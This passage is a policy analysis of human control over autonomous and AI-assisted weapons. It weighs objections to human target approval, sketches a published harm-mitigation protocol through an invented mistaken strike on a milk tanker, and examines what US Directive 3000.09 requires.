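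Arkin is right that soldiers make mistakes. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in August 2009, about 20 hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that enemy fighters were closing in. He authorized his men to fire, they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos still wants humans to make the decision to attack in close ground combat, where a child crouching by a road might be playing, hurt or planting a bomb. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean.

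The doubtful premise is that machines will become better than soldiers at this where it matters most. That may well happen, given how quickly the software is improving, but the combat record doesn't show it yet, and neither incident in Ukraine provides an error rate.

Even if the premise comes true, the relevant comparison is between a machine alone and a machine whose targets a person can refuse, not between a machine and a soldier. Suppose soldiers would pick the wrong target in 50 of 1,000 attacks and the machine in 20. If a reviewer catches 30 percent of the machine's errors, 14 remain. Her refusals can't create a new wrong attack because they can only stop attacks. If she could also pick targets herself, she might attack one that the software had correctly rejected. An army could prevent that by requiring both the software and the reviewer to agree, which the commitment doesn't forbid.

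A human reviewer will refuse some valid targets and delay attacks on others, and soldiers may die because an enemy launcher survived. If machines became so accurate that she caught almost no mistakes, this harm could outweigh the benefit of review, and Arkin's argument would then defeat the case for target approval. It would have little force against bounded approval, under which the machine already picks the targets within limits. A defensive exception doesn't answer Arkin's argument, because the argument is mostly about soldiers firing at people.

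### Whether humans already decide

In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a monograph for the US Army War College, Deveraux (2026) argues that the debate focuses too much on the last moments of a strike. People design the weapon, give it a mission, and choose when and where to use it, and the weapon acts independently only within limits they have set. Deveraux concludes that humans are therefore "always in control" and that a rule about what an operator does after activation addresses the wrong problem.

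The premises are true, but the conclusion doesn't follow. People can set every condition for an event without deciding that it should happen. In Zaporizhzhia, people designed the drone, picked the gas station and chose the day, and the explosion still killed three bystanders near a building that the drone was supposed to avoid. If that counts as human control, then probably every autonomous attack does.

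Deveraux has a better reply, because his proposals don't depend on calling everything control. He wants the Pentagon to certify operators, specify which commanders may release a weapon, restrict its use and investigate what goes wrong. Before each mission, staff would complete a checklist covering flight paths, engagement areas and how long the weapon may operate without human contact. Commanders would narrow the list of permitted targets to suit the weapon and the phase of the operation. Adding a maximum number of engagements would make his proposals very close to bounded approval.

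Deveraux's argument counts against a rule that someone must approve each target, but not against firm limits on area, time and type of target, which he recommends himself. He quotes Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, who calls such a rule an "undue burden" in combat if it extends to every aspect of an engagement. The remaining dispute is over who should set the limits. Deveraux would leave most restrictions to commanders, because sweeping bans limit a weapon's usefulness. A bright-line rule would fix at least the maximum area and duration in advance, because a commander under pressure is the person most likely to stretch them.

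An exception for defensive weapons would make little difference here, because Deveraux already treats missile defence separately, as human-machine teamwork. His scenarios for autonomous weapons include hunting for important targets and denying terrain to an enemy.

### Jamming

A drone that needs human permission to attack cannot attack once the enemy jams its link. If one side requires permission, the other can defend itself cheaply by jamming. This is a strong objection to requiring a human decision, because jamming is routine in Ukraine.

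It assumes, however, that permission has to come at the last moment. Under target approval, an operator can pick a truck while the link still works, and the drone can finish the attack after the link fails. According to Meduza, this was the only way Russia and Ukraine had used machine vision on a large scale before the Zaporizhzhia attack. Cable-guided drones avoid radio jamming, though the cable limits where they can go. Jamming did not cut the Molniya off from its operator, because its builders hadn't given it an antenna.

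Requiring target approval prevents a weapon from searching for a new target after it loses its link to the operator. This is a serious drawback when the launcher is in a jammed valley and no one has found it. Deveraux notes that US policy already creates an extra burden of this kind. A weapon that can't complete its mission within the limits and can't reach an operator for new guidance must destroy itself or return to base. There are no good public figures on how many successful strikes a stricter rule would prevent.

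Jamming is a strong objection to target approval in particular, because bounded approval would let the drone search the valley. The exception drafters would use for missile defence wouldn't solve the problem, since it covers only defence against incoming weapons, and a drone searching for targets behind enemy lines isn't defending against one.

Jamming is also a reason for caution about bounded approval. Nobody can verify what a drone saw or attacked on a jammed mission, even afterwards, as Castellanos-Jankiewicz stresses. Mistakes are therefore hardest to find in the conditions where autonomy is most useful. One compromise is to allow unsupervised searches only for things that civilians don't own. Deveraux gives air-defence systems and tracked vehicles as examples, though he thinks that permitting only these would limit the weapons too much. He also suggests that a policy could forbid attacks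 on people and on wheeled vehicles that look like civilian ones. A drone searching alone then couldn't attack the launcher in the barn, which is sensible if the launcher could be mistaken for a milk tanker.

### Rivals

The rivalry objection is that other states will build weapons that attack without human approval, whatever anyone promises, and that these weapons will beat slower ones. A state that binds itself would therefore lose, and defeat by such a rival would be worse than the harm the rule prevents. The objection is most persuasive for a country fighting for its survival. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* asks how such a country should balance survival and ethics.

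The first premise looks sound. Ukraine says Russia has tested autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026, and Ukraine's former defence minister said his own country was testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently. Simpson and Müller answered that the landmine treaty shows states can agree to give up a weapon. That answer is weaker now that five of Russia's neighbours have left the treaty.

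The second premise is less secure, because the combat record doesn't show that removing the human wins battles. Kokhanovskyy's company hasn't repeated its test, and in Zaporizhzhia the drone missed its target while others failed to explode. These are early trials, and later versions may do much better. But in most attacks, the advantage would come from saving the seconds or minutes that approval takes, or from searching where no communication link works. An army can get much of the benefit of AI from faster detection and planning while a person still approves the target.

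A state also doesn't have to copy a weapon to defend against it. Interceptors, jammers and decoys may all stop an autonomous drone. An exception for incoming weapons would let a state that keeps the rule defend itself without waiting for a human decision. This would address the most alarming form of the objection, that a rival's swarm could arrive before officers have time to respond. But the rule could still put the state at a disadvantage when attacking. If a rival's drones could hunt for artillery under jamming and its own could not, it might lose lives and ground.

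A government that fears falling behind its rivals has at most a reason to choose a looser rule than human approval of targets, not a reason to reject every rule. No rival would gain a decisive advantage from weapons that attack without even an order to deploy them. Limits on where and how long weapons may operate would hinder the government's forces little if commanders could renew them.

### Missiles, swarms and a defensive exception

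Some weapons arrive too fast for anyone to approve each interception. A missile that flies at 850 metres a second and appears 25 kilometres from a ship will hit it in about 29 seconds. An officer might approve one interception in that time, but not 20. If a rule requires her to approve all 20, sailors will die because interceptions that anyone would have approved came too late.

Speed is less of a problem with drones. A drone flying at 200 kilometres an hour takes 54 seconds to cover three kilometres. If 64 arrive together, a single operator has less than a second for each. But she can see the whole wave, which makes it a specific group of targets, and target approval lets her approve the group in one decision. Small Wars Journal reported that Kokhanovskyy himself is building an automated battery of 64 interceptor drones that, for now, requires a human at the last step. He boasts of a "Terminator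 mode" yet keeps a person in his air-defence system, which is a reason for some scepticism about the claim that swarms are always too fast.

The speed objection defeats only target approval, since the other two readings already permit automatic defence. Since the problem is confined to one kind of situation, an exception can solve it without weakening the rule for attacks elsewhere. It could read:

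> A named officer may set a defensive system to fire automatically for up to 12 hours around a marked area. In this mode, the system may engage only missiles, rockets, shells and uncrewed aircraft heading into the area. It may not engage people, crewed aircraft, vehicles, vessels or launch sites.

The requirement would still serve nearly all of its purpose with this exception, because an officer remains responsible for switching the system on and the system doesn't target people. Excluding launch sites from the exception also reduces the risk of escalation, since a false alarm would waste interceptors without hitting the other side's territory. It also stops commanders from calling an attack on a launcher "defence" because the launcher might fire later.

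The exception wouldn't make automatic defence safe. In 2003 the Patriot system mistook the British Tornado for an anti-radiation missile, so a rule that allowed it to engage only missiles would not by itself have saved the crew. Commanders would still have to keep friendly aircraft out of the zone or switch to manual control when any were nearby. Because such a fault could recur at every battery with the same software, they would also have to stop automatic fire everywhere after a mistaken engagement until someone had found the cause. Debris falling on a city can also kill people, so the officer needs to consider what is below before turning the system on.

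Sparrow foresaw pressure for speed beyond missile defence. He expected human approval to solve his problem in the short to medium term, but thought the tempo of battle would eventually make the operator a disadvantage. Commanders will have reasons to ask for the missile-defence exception to cover more, and each time they should have to show that a person lacks the time to decide. Uncrewed boats packed with explosives, for example, are also incoming weapons, but on radar they can look like fishing boats. An explosive boat that appears ten kilometres away and travels at 80 kilometres an hour takes seven and a half minutes to arrive, so a person has time to check what it is.

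## What a published protocol for limiting harm would contain

A *harm-mitigation protocol* is a written procedure for preventing, detecting, investigating and answering for unintended harm from military operations. It covers matters that a rule requiring a human decision doesn't settle. If an officer approves an attack on a missile launcher outside a village and the weapon hits a milk tanker instead, the rule establishes who approved the attack. The protocol should cover whether anyone had tested the software, who has to report the mistake, and whether the driver's family will get an answer.

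### Why principles are not enough

Human Rights Watch complains that international initiatives on military AI have not gone beyond abstract language about "responsibility". *The Tactical Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli and Afina, 2025) lists reliability, traceability and governability among NATO's principles for using AI. A crew tracking a truck would struggle to turn any of these words into an instruction. The table gives invented examples of four kinds of document and what the crew could learn from each.

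| Document | What it might contain | What the crew learns |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | "Our forces will use AI responsibly." | Nothing definite |
| Policy | "Commanders must be able to stop any attack that software recommends." | That there should be a way to stop, but not when to use it |
| Protocol | "If sensors lose a moving target for more than five seconds, the crew must identify it again and get a new approval." | What to do when the truck drives under trees |
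| Rules of engagement | "Until Friday, crews may attack launchers only in the northern valley." | Whether they may attack this truck today |

Rules of engagement are the most specific, but commanders change them from one operation to the next and have good reason to keep them secret. A protocol lasts longer, so outsiders can compare it with what the forces do. The closest document most armies already have is a standard operating procedure. Persi Paoli and Afina point out that several armies have detailed procedures for drones, with steps for a lost signal or an emergency landing. They suggest similar procedures for AI that cover checks before a mission, who may activate a system and how to override it.

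Publishing principles alone doesn't meet the second commitment, because nobody could use them to show a breach. A unit that tests its software after every update and one that never does can both claim to value reliability. The US-led Political Declaration of 2023 has the same problem, as it asks for "appropriate care" in using military AI. West (2024), in *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, observes that the phrase is not a term in the law of war or international criminal law, and concludes that armed forces need doctrine on predictability, training and discipline to give it meaning.

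The AutoPractices Project's toolkit is more specific than a set of principles but less specific than a protocol. It collects recommendations from 49 experts for each stage in a system's life, from planning to retirement. One is to decide how long a system may operate before somebody must review or retest it, but each force has to set that limit itself. This makes the toolkit a good checklist for drafters. The recommendations are based on expert opinion gathered through surveys, interviews and workshops, not on trials of whether the practices reduce harm.

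### Before the attack

A full protocol would have ten parts: scope and definitions, approval, testing, checks for civilians, conditions for stopping, records, incident reports, investigation and redress, outside audit, and revision. Suppose an army with such a protocol uses software to find and track vehicles. The supplier updates the software on a Monday, and at 14:10 on Tuesday the software marks a truck near a barn as a launcher.

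The protocol's *scope* should cover any software that finds, tracks, ranks or recommends targets, estimates civilian harm or helps to investigate an attack, whatever the army bought it for. Otherwise, someone might argue that rules on targeting don't apply to the software because the army originally bought it to sort drone video. The scope should include investigation because the Pentagon cut civilian-protection staff and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work, as Turse (2026) reported in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*. If similar software both recommends targets and assesses the results, it could make the same mistake in both tasks.

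The definitions also determine what the army has to count. The most complete existing model is the Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (Instruction 3000.17, 2023), which applies to nearly all US operations involving force. It defines civilian harm as civilian deaths and injuries and damage to civilian property. Where practicable, US forces must also consider wider effects, such as the loss of essential services.

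Under the *approval* part of the invented protocol, a major may approve an attack if staff expect no civilian casualties. A general must approve it if they expect any, and the minister must decide if they expect more than a set number. An attack at the barn could kill people in the nearest houses, so the major approves an attack only on the open road, between 14:20 and 14:50. The protocol also limits how many targets she may review in an hour, in line with Human Rights Watch's recommendation that the speed and scale of AI not exceed what its users can comprehend.

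The White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013) set approval rules for President Barack Obama's strikes and raids outside active war zones. An agency head could approve killing a named person only if the other senior officials agreed unanimously and the president knew about it. The agency head could not delegate this power. If the officials disagreed, or the target was American, the case went to the president. This process would be far too slow for an air campaign with hundreds of targets a day, but a protocol could also ban delegating approval of the most dangerous attacks.

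The *testing* part should require testers to run the software on pictures it has never seen, taken in the region and season where the army will use it. AutoPractices warns that a system trained mainly on data from one region may not work elsewhere. The protocol also needs a pass mark, such as mistaking at most 1 percent of civilian trucks for launchers. Testers can be 95 percent confident that the software meets this limit if it makes no mistakes on 299 independent pictures of civilian trucks, the smallest *n* for which 0.99<sup>*n*</sup> is below 0.05. A test on 20 pictures would show very little, because software slightly over the limit would probably get them all right.

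Even software that passes its tests can be wrong most of the time when it reports a launcher. If it scans 5,000 civilian trucks and ten launchers in a day and mistakes 1 percent of the trucks for launchers, it produces 50 false alarms. If it also finds nine of the ten launchers, only 9 of its 59 alerts, or about 15 percent, are correct. Publishing only the 1 percent error rate would be misleading, so the protocol should also require the army to record how many alerts are correct in actual use.

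Human Rights Watch wants states to stop using AI as a basis for targeting decisions until they have safeguards in place, including reliable and explainable systems. A protocol could apply the same idea to each function separately, keeping it switched off until it passes its test. This would be easier for a government at war to accept. But it only works if testers know what has changed, and AutoPractices advises forces not to trust suppliers' claims too much. In the invented case, the supplier describes Monday's update as an improvement to the display. The testers check only that the software still recognises launchers, which it does. They don't check its tracking, which the update also changed.

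The next part of the protocol covers *checks for civilians* and protected sites. Instruction 3000.17 requires US commands to keep no-strike lists and to give aid groups and other outsiders a way to nominate sites. It also calls for efforts such as red teaming, in which colleagues try to prove an identification wrong. The invented army's list includes a clinic near the barn, reported by an aid group, but the road is well away from the clinic. An officer who hasn't seen the software's label looks at the video and identifies launch rails on the truck. The protocol also forbids staff to rely on any database entry older than 30 days without a new picture, because outdated data was behind the strike on the school in Minab. So far the army has done nearly everything right, and the truck is a launcher.

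### During the attack

The protocol's *conditions for stopping* require the crew to abort if the approval expires, if civilians come too close or if the sensors lose the truck. At 14:26 the truck drives under some trees and the sensors lose it for 40 seconds. When a milk tanker comes out on the other side, the software assigns the truck's track to it and displays one unbroken line. The crew fires at 14:29 and kills the tanker's driver.

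The protocol had the right rule, but the crew couldn't follow it because the screen didn't show the gap. AutoPractices recommends displays that show users when a system isn't performing as expected. A drafter could make this testable, for example by requiring the track to change colour whenever the software is estimating a target's position without current sensor data.

A protocol also needs conditions for suspending the software itself. If there is good reason to suspect a fault, the suspension should cover every unit with the same version, as in automatic missile defence. Human Rights Watch argues that withdrawing a system after an army has fielded it too early is not a sufficient safeguard. In this case, suspension comes too late for the driver, but it might protect other people from the same fault.

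### After the attack

The aircrew sees milk on the road and reports it, and by 15:30 the army has suspended the tracking function everywhere. The *incident reporting* part should set a deadline for a written account. Under the 2013 White House rules, agencies had 48 hours to report on the operation, the basis for believing it met the criteria, the number of combatants killed or wounded, any collateral damage and the weapons used. For AI, the report should also give the software version. Reports should cover near misses too, such as a wrong label that a crew notices before firing, because these can reveal a fault before it kills anyone. Some of the 2026 bills in Congress would create a repository for such incidents.

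Villagers also need a way to report harm, because pilots will not always see whom they have hit. Instruction 3000.17 requires the Pentagon to maintain public channels for these reports, including one online.

Investigators need adequate records to find the cause. The protocol should require the army to save the raw sensor data as well as the log of approvals and a recording of the screen. AutoPractices compares this to the black boxes in civilian aircraft. Persi Paoli and Afina also propose that operations rooms log all orders related to AI systems. In the invented case, the raw video shows the 40-second gap and the recorded screen does not. Without both recordings, the army might have blamed the crew for ignoring a lost track. An army also has to preserve its records for years, and it may stop doing so. Turse reported that the Pentagon scrapped a records database when it cut its civilian-protection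 staff.

The *investigation* can follow Instruction 3000.17 closely. Its reviewers must not have been directly involved in the event, and they ask whether civilian harm "more likely than not" resulted from the operation. They must consider outside sources, including witnesses and social media, and they can reach a finding without pictures of the site. If new information could change the result, they must reopen the case. A finding of harm doesn't mean anyone broke the law, which should make it easier for a unit to admit a mistake.

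The American model is weaker on *redress*. It lists possible responses, including condolences, payments, medical care and repairs, but commanders decide "whether, how, and when" to offer them, and nobody can enforce it in court. Human Rights Watch wants victims to have accessible ways to obtain a remedy. Under the invented protocol, the driver's family gets a written answer within 60 days and can appeal to an official outside the chain of command.

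An *outside audit* is necessary because most attacks never produce a complaint. The auditor should pick attacks at random. If the tracking fault affected 5 percent of 2,000 attacks, a random sample of 100 would include at least one affected attack more than 99 percent of the time. If it affected only 1 percent, the chance would be about 64 percent, so detecting rare faults requires larger samples. In this case, the auditor finds two more attacks with hidden gaps, both of which happened to hit the right truck, and learns that the supplier's description misled the testers.

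The auditor also has to be able to report unwelcome findings without losing the job. Current and former national security personnel told ProPublica that the Trump administration had fired inspectors general (Allam, 2026, *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*). An auditor would be safer if the legislature made the appointment and only the legislature could dismiss them.

Finally, the protocol needs *revision dates*. The 2013 White House rules called for senior officials to review them after twelve months. AI software changes fast enough to justify a review every six months and after any serious incident. In the invented case, the new version requires a full test after every update, however the supplier describes the update. The old version should stay in force until a new one replaces it, because letting it expire first could leave the army with no rules. Both versions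 should stay online so readers can see what changed.

### What to publish and what to keep secret

An army has to keep some details of such a protocol secret, but not the whole protocol. The table sorts each part into what anyone may read, what legislators with security clearance may also read, and what only the armed forces and a cleared auditor should see.

| Part | Public | Legislators | Secret |
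|---|---|---|---|
| Scope and definitions | Full text | Names of all systems covered | How each system recognises targets |
| Approval | Ranks that may approve each kind of attack | Civilian-harm thresholds | Names of approving officers |
| Testing | Method, pass marks and whether each system passed | Detailed results | Test pictures and known weaknesses |
| Checks for civilians | Required checks and how to nominate a site | How often staff skipped a check | Sensors and informants |
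| Stopping | Conditions for aborting and suspending | Each suspension and its cause | Signals that an enemy could imitate |
| Records | What the army keeps and for how long | Records of sampled attacks | Other raw records |
| Incident reports | Deadlines and quarterly totals | Individual reports | Intelligence sources |
| Investigation and redress | Findings, casualties and payments | Full investigations | Identities of witnesses at risk |
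| Audit | Main findings | Full report | Technical annexes |
| Revision | Dates and changes to the public text | Changes to the secret text | Nothing further |

Persi Paoli and Afina suggest that states unwilling to publish their doctrine on AI could release a short, unclassified summary. This would improve on principles, but a summary can leave out the step that an army failed to take, so the public column should contain the actual wording of the rules wherever possible.

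The 2013 strike rules are an example of publication with redactions. In May 2013 the White House released a fact sheet with "certain key elements" of the rules and kept the full text secret. The 18-page document came out in August 2016 in connection with a freedom-of-information suit by the American Civil Liberties Union, Lawfare reported. It showed who approved strikes, how quickly agencies had to report and when they had to notify Congress. Before a strike, officials needed "near certainty" that the target was present and that no non-combatants would be hurt. They also had to conclude that capture was not feasible.

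The redactions removed one of the conditions that every strike had to meet and much of what a file on a proposed target had to contain. The Intercept's *White House finally releases its playbook for killing and capturing terror suspects* (2016) objected that the text gave no new insight into when, where and under what authority officials could have someone killed, or what intelligence they needed. These omissions seriously limit anyone trying to judge a particular strike. The procedural parts are still useful, because a legislator can ask whether the 48-hour report exists without knowing what intelligence was in the file.

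The document also described how officials could depart from its usual requirements. An agency could ask the president to approve a lawful strike that didn't meet them if there was a "fleeting opportunity" or an extraordinary case. The quarterly totals under a protocol for AI should include such departures along with waivers.

### Whether publication helps an enemy

An enemy can read a published protocol too. If he learned that a major may approve only attacks expected to kill no civilians, and a general only those expected to kill three or fewer, he could keep four civilians beside every launcher. If he learned that the software fails in snow, he would move his launchers in snow. If he learned that crews must stop when a bus appears, he would have a reason to park a bus next to each launcher.

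This is a good argument for keeping the thresholds and weaknesses secret, as in the table. The public needs to know that a limit exists, who set it and how often the army exceeded it. An enemy may be able to work out some of the thresholds by watching which targets the army leaves alone, but could do so even if the procedure were secret.

The bus is a harder problem. The duty under Article 57 to call off an excessive attack is public and already gives an enemy a reason to use a bus, so a protocol adds to that incentive only where it is stricter than the law. The "near certainty" test was much stricter, and a man who knew about it could make himself safer by staying among civilians. The published rule could refer such an attack to a higher officer instead of forbidding it, so that no enemy could count on being left alone. The Obama administration evidently accepted the risk when it left the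 test readable in the 2016 release, but outsiders can't tell how many targets, if any, escaped as a result.

Facts that are harmless on their own can also reveal sensitive information when combined. Instruction 3000.17 tells commands to check for this before publishing reports, because an adversary might recognise a pattern in sensitive tactics. Publishing every three months, and giving a district instead of exact coordinates, would reduce this risk. A family that needs the exact location to match a strike to a death could ask for it privately.

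An enemy might also exploit the reporting system by inventing casualties. Under Instruction 3000.17, commanders may withhold or delay information to avoid spreading suspected disinformation. The concern is reasonable, but an embarrassed commander could use the same power to suppress a true report. If legislators received every withheld report with the reason for withholding it, misuse would be harder to hide.

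Secrecy also deprives the army of information it needs to avoid hitting the wrong things. An aid group can't put its clinic on the no-strike list if it doesn't know how, and villagers can't report a milk tanker to an office they have never heard of, so these parts of a protocol have to be public to work.

### What happened to Instruction 3000.17

Instruction 3000.17 came close to meeting the second commitment, although it wasn't written specifically for AI. It required each combatant command, the headquarters that runs US operations in a region, to publish a report at least quarterly. The report had to list new incidents with tracking numbers and give the results of completed reviews, briefly explaining any finding that US forces were probably not responsible. Commands would have dedicated cells to assess harm, and a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence would train their staff and share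 lessons.

The Trump administration ended the wider program behind the instruction in 2025, Allam reported. Senior officers had advised Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to keep it (Rose and Allam, 2026, *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*). *Pentagon cut its civilian-harm unit from nearly 200 staff* (Direct Message News, 2026) reports that about two dozen staff remained, a number that needs confirmation from a stronger source. In July 2026, lawmakers warned that the administration was endangering service members and might be violating the law (Rose, 2026, *Hegseth “defunded, impeded” efforts to protect civilians, lawmakers say*). In September, the United States sent no delegation when a civilian-protection group it had co-founded met at NATO headquarters (Allam and Rose, 2026, *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*).

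The text of the instruction outlasted the program. On June 9, 2026, the Pentagon, now called the Department of War, issued a memorandum on casualty figures, DTM-26-001, that still cites Instruction 3000.17 as a source of standards. A reader who found only the instruction online would badly overestimate how much work was going on. A protocol should therefore require the ministry to publish how many people work on each part and how much it spends on each.

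The Department of War's memorandum *Credible Information for Public Communications Regarding Casualty and Fatality Figures* (2026) carries out a 2024 law. It forbids officials to cite as authoritative any casualty figures that come from US-designated terrorist organizations, from government bodies those organizations control, or from sources that rely on either. Officials may mention such figures to rebut them. The memorandum contains nothing on AI or the approval of attacks. It expires after a year, and the department must write its contents into a permanent instruction on public affairs.

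Its effect on uncertain cases could be larger. Under Instruction 3000.17, if reviewers conclude that civilians probably died but can't establish how many, the public report should give a range where practicable. The memorandum orders officials who lack credible information from an appropriate source not to estimate, and to state that they can't provide an assessment. Officials can follow both rules if they treat a completed review as credible information. But if the tanker's driver had died in a town that a designated group governs, and the only death count came from the town's hospital, a cautious spokesman would probably give no number. Investigators could still use the hospital's report as a lead, because the memorandum restricts only public communications.

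### Whether publication changes conduct

The American record doesn't show that publishing rules makes armed forces follow them. Obama's fact sheet appeared in the same month as the rules it summarised, so any change in strikes after May 2013 could have come from the rules alone. Publication also didn't stop President Trump from replacing the rules little more than a year after the full text became public (White House, 2017).

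The Pentagon acknowledged that US operations killed 153 civilians in 2025, but its count left out deaths from strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). Publishing the figure let outsiders see what it excluded and challenge it, but the article gives no indication that the figure altered later operations.

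Some evidence suggests that the program reduced harm. Current and former officials told Allam that its policies would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians hurt over the previous year, and Rose and Allam reported that US forces had killed hundreds of noncombatants since the cuts. Some of those officials may have worked on the program and had reason to defend it. The United States also fought a major war with Iran in this period, which would have raised deaths under any rules. Even if the program worked, the benefit could have come from better planning and more staff, and publication may have added little.

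Rose and Allam also reported that the backlash might lead to a partial restoration of the program. That would be the best sign in this record that public scrutiny can change policy, though the change would owe more to reporters and lawmakers than to the published instruction. A better test would have some commands publish their protocols and quarterly reports a year before others, with an auditor counting mistaken attacks the same way in both groups.

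## What US Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's main public rule on human judgement in attacks is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Ash Carter, then deputy secretary of defence, issued it in 2012, and the latest public version took effect on January 25, 2023. Unlike a harm-mitigation protocol, it deals mostly with how the Pentagon designs, tests and approves weapons before troops use them. It neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop, though people have said it does both.

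### Which weapons it covers

The directive classifies a weapon as autonomous if the weapon itself selects the target, and as semi-autonomous if an operator does. An autonomous weapon counts as *operator-supervised* if an operator can end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. The weapon doesn't have to wait for the operator's approval to attack.

The 2012 definition, as the Federation of American Scientists quoted it at the time, referred to a "human operator", while the 2023 edition has only "operator". The change is harmless because the new glossary defines an operator as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system", which excludes a program that picks targets.

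The directive's two main definitions overlap. A weapon is autonomous if it *can* select and engage targets by itself, and semi-autonomous if its users *intend* it to engage only targets that an operator has selected. Anduril's Altius drone, which can carry out a whole mission alone but reportedly waits for an operator's consent, fits both. The directive exempts a semi-autonomous weapon from senior review unless the Pentagon intends it to act autonomously in one of its modes. So whether the Altius needs this review depends on the Pentagon's plans, which outsiders can't learn by examining the drone.

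The directive doesn't cover cyber weapons, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, manually guided munitions, mines, unexploded ordnance or anything that isn't a weapon system.

| System | Treatment in the 2023 text | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Heat-seeking missile fired at an aircraft the pilot chose | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Phalanx gun in automatic mode defending a crewed ship from missiles, with a sailor supervising | Autonomous, but exempt as local defence | No |
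| CAPTOR mine | Outside the directive, because it is a mine | No |
| Attack drone that a pilot steers through a cable | Probably outside, as a manually guided munition | No |
| Maven recommending a truck to an officer | Generally outside, as software that isn't a weapon system | No |
| Drone that searches a valley for launchers and attacks them by itself | Autonomous | Yes, twice |

### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" means

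The directive's central requirement is that weapons be designed to allow appropriate human judgment. Its glossary defines technical terms such as "state transition matrix", but it doesn't define "appropriate" or "judgment".

The word "appropriate" is deliberately vague. The US government called it a "flexible term" in an August 2018 paper quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), and explained that the right level of judgement can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. This is reasonable up to a point, but the directive gives reviewers no scale or minimum to work from.

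The Congressional Research Service (CRS), which provides research to members of Congress, also interprets "judgment" broadly. It takes the word to mean human involvement in decisions about "how, when, where, and why" to use a weapon, rather than manual control of it. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) quotes an example from the CRS analyst Kelley Sayler, in which a person assesses the surroundings and decides to deploy a weapon that can then operate by itself.

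The CRS's list omits *what* to attack, which is half of what the first commitment would reserve for a human. Sayler's example is deployment approval, the loosest of the three readings of "final decision" and the only one the directive fully satisfies. The directive doesn't require target approval, because it lets the Pentagon field weapons that find their own targets. An operator does select the targets of a semi-autonomous weapon, but nothing obliges the Pentagon to choose that kind of weapon, and the operator's selection has no time limit.

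The directive partly requires bounded approval. A weapon must keep to a time and area "consistent with commander and operator intentions", so if a commander intends it to operate in one valley for two hours, it should keep to those limits. But the directive sets no maximum time or area and doesn't limit the number of attacks, so a commander who intends a weapon to operate along a whole front for a whole summer also complies.

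Even the requirement that a person approve deployment is partly inferred, because no sentence in the directive says that a person must activate the weapon. People who authorise, direct or operate one must do so "with appropriate care", and displays must give operators clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The drafters seem to have assumed that somebody would decide to deploy the weapon, which was a safer assumption before software began assigning drones to targets.

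Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision at the Pentagon, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. The CRS also corrects news reports that US policy forbids autonomous weapons. Yet an unnamed Pentagon official said in June 2026 that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. That can't be what the text requires, since it includes a procedure for approving weapons that attack without further human action. The official may still have described practice accurately, because the armed forces can be stricter than their own rule.

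Just Security also concludes that the US military doesn't currently authorise any offensive fully autonomous weapons, but the directive's text doesn't establish this. The directive makes their use depend on approval by senior officials, who could have given it without telling the public.

### Design and testing

Semi-autonomous weapons don't need the senior review, but they must still meet the directive's design and testing requirements. The Pentagon must test each weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who is trying to fool it. Its lawyers must review whether the weapon is lawful. The display must be understandable to trained operators and should make clear which actions they perform and which the system performs. The technology must be suitably "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel".

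The Pentagon has to keep testing after the first operational trials. When engineers change the software, testers must check that the safety features still work and look for new operating states, such as a new search mode. They must also pay attention to the state transition matrix, which describes how the weapon can move between states. In the second Patriot accident of 2003, the director gave an order meant only as preparation, but it moved the system into an engagement. Under the directive, a software change that altered a transition like this could require a new test of the whole weapon.

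These requirements are demanding and more specific than the phrase about human judgement, but they set no numerical standard for passing. Developers must minimise failures, which the glossary defines as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". An under secretary is responsible for overseeing the creation of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. A launcher-hunting drone that mistook one truck in 100 for a launcher might pass or fail, depending on what the reviewers found acceptable.

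### The two-stage senior review

Suppose the Army wants to develop this drone. It is autonomous and offensive, so no exemption applies, and senior officials must review it twice. The first review comes before *formal development*, which begins after engineers review a preliminary design or, in the largest programs, at a decision point called Milestone B. The second comes before *fielding*, when the Army makes the drone available for operational use. The full text, reproduced in AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), gives the officials a separate checklist for each review.

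| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
| Human judgement | The design lets commanders and operators exercise it | A demonstration shows that they can, with the actual display, training and procedures |
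| Testing | The Army has plans for realistic tests | The tests have assessed reliability and shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| Risk to bystanders | The design and planned use account for it | No separate item |
| Later changes | No separate item | The Army monitors changes in surroundings, data and use that could cause failures |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

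All three officials must approve at each stage, so any one of them can block the drone. This is a real safeguard, particularly because the vice chairman is a military officer and the under secretaries are political appointees with different responsibilities. Oddly, the directive lists risk to bystanders as a separate item only at the first stage, before there is a finished weapon to test. The tests before fielding should still reveal some of that risk, since the directive counts excessive collateral damage as an unintended engagement.

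An approval covers the drone for a certain kind of mission, target and environment. If the Army later wants to use it against fuel trucks or in a city, it needs a new review only when the change is substantial enough to fall outside the original approval. These limits apply to the weapon rather than to individual attacks, so three signatures could cover any number of attacks.

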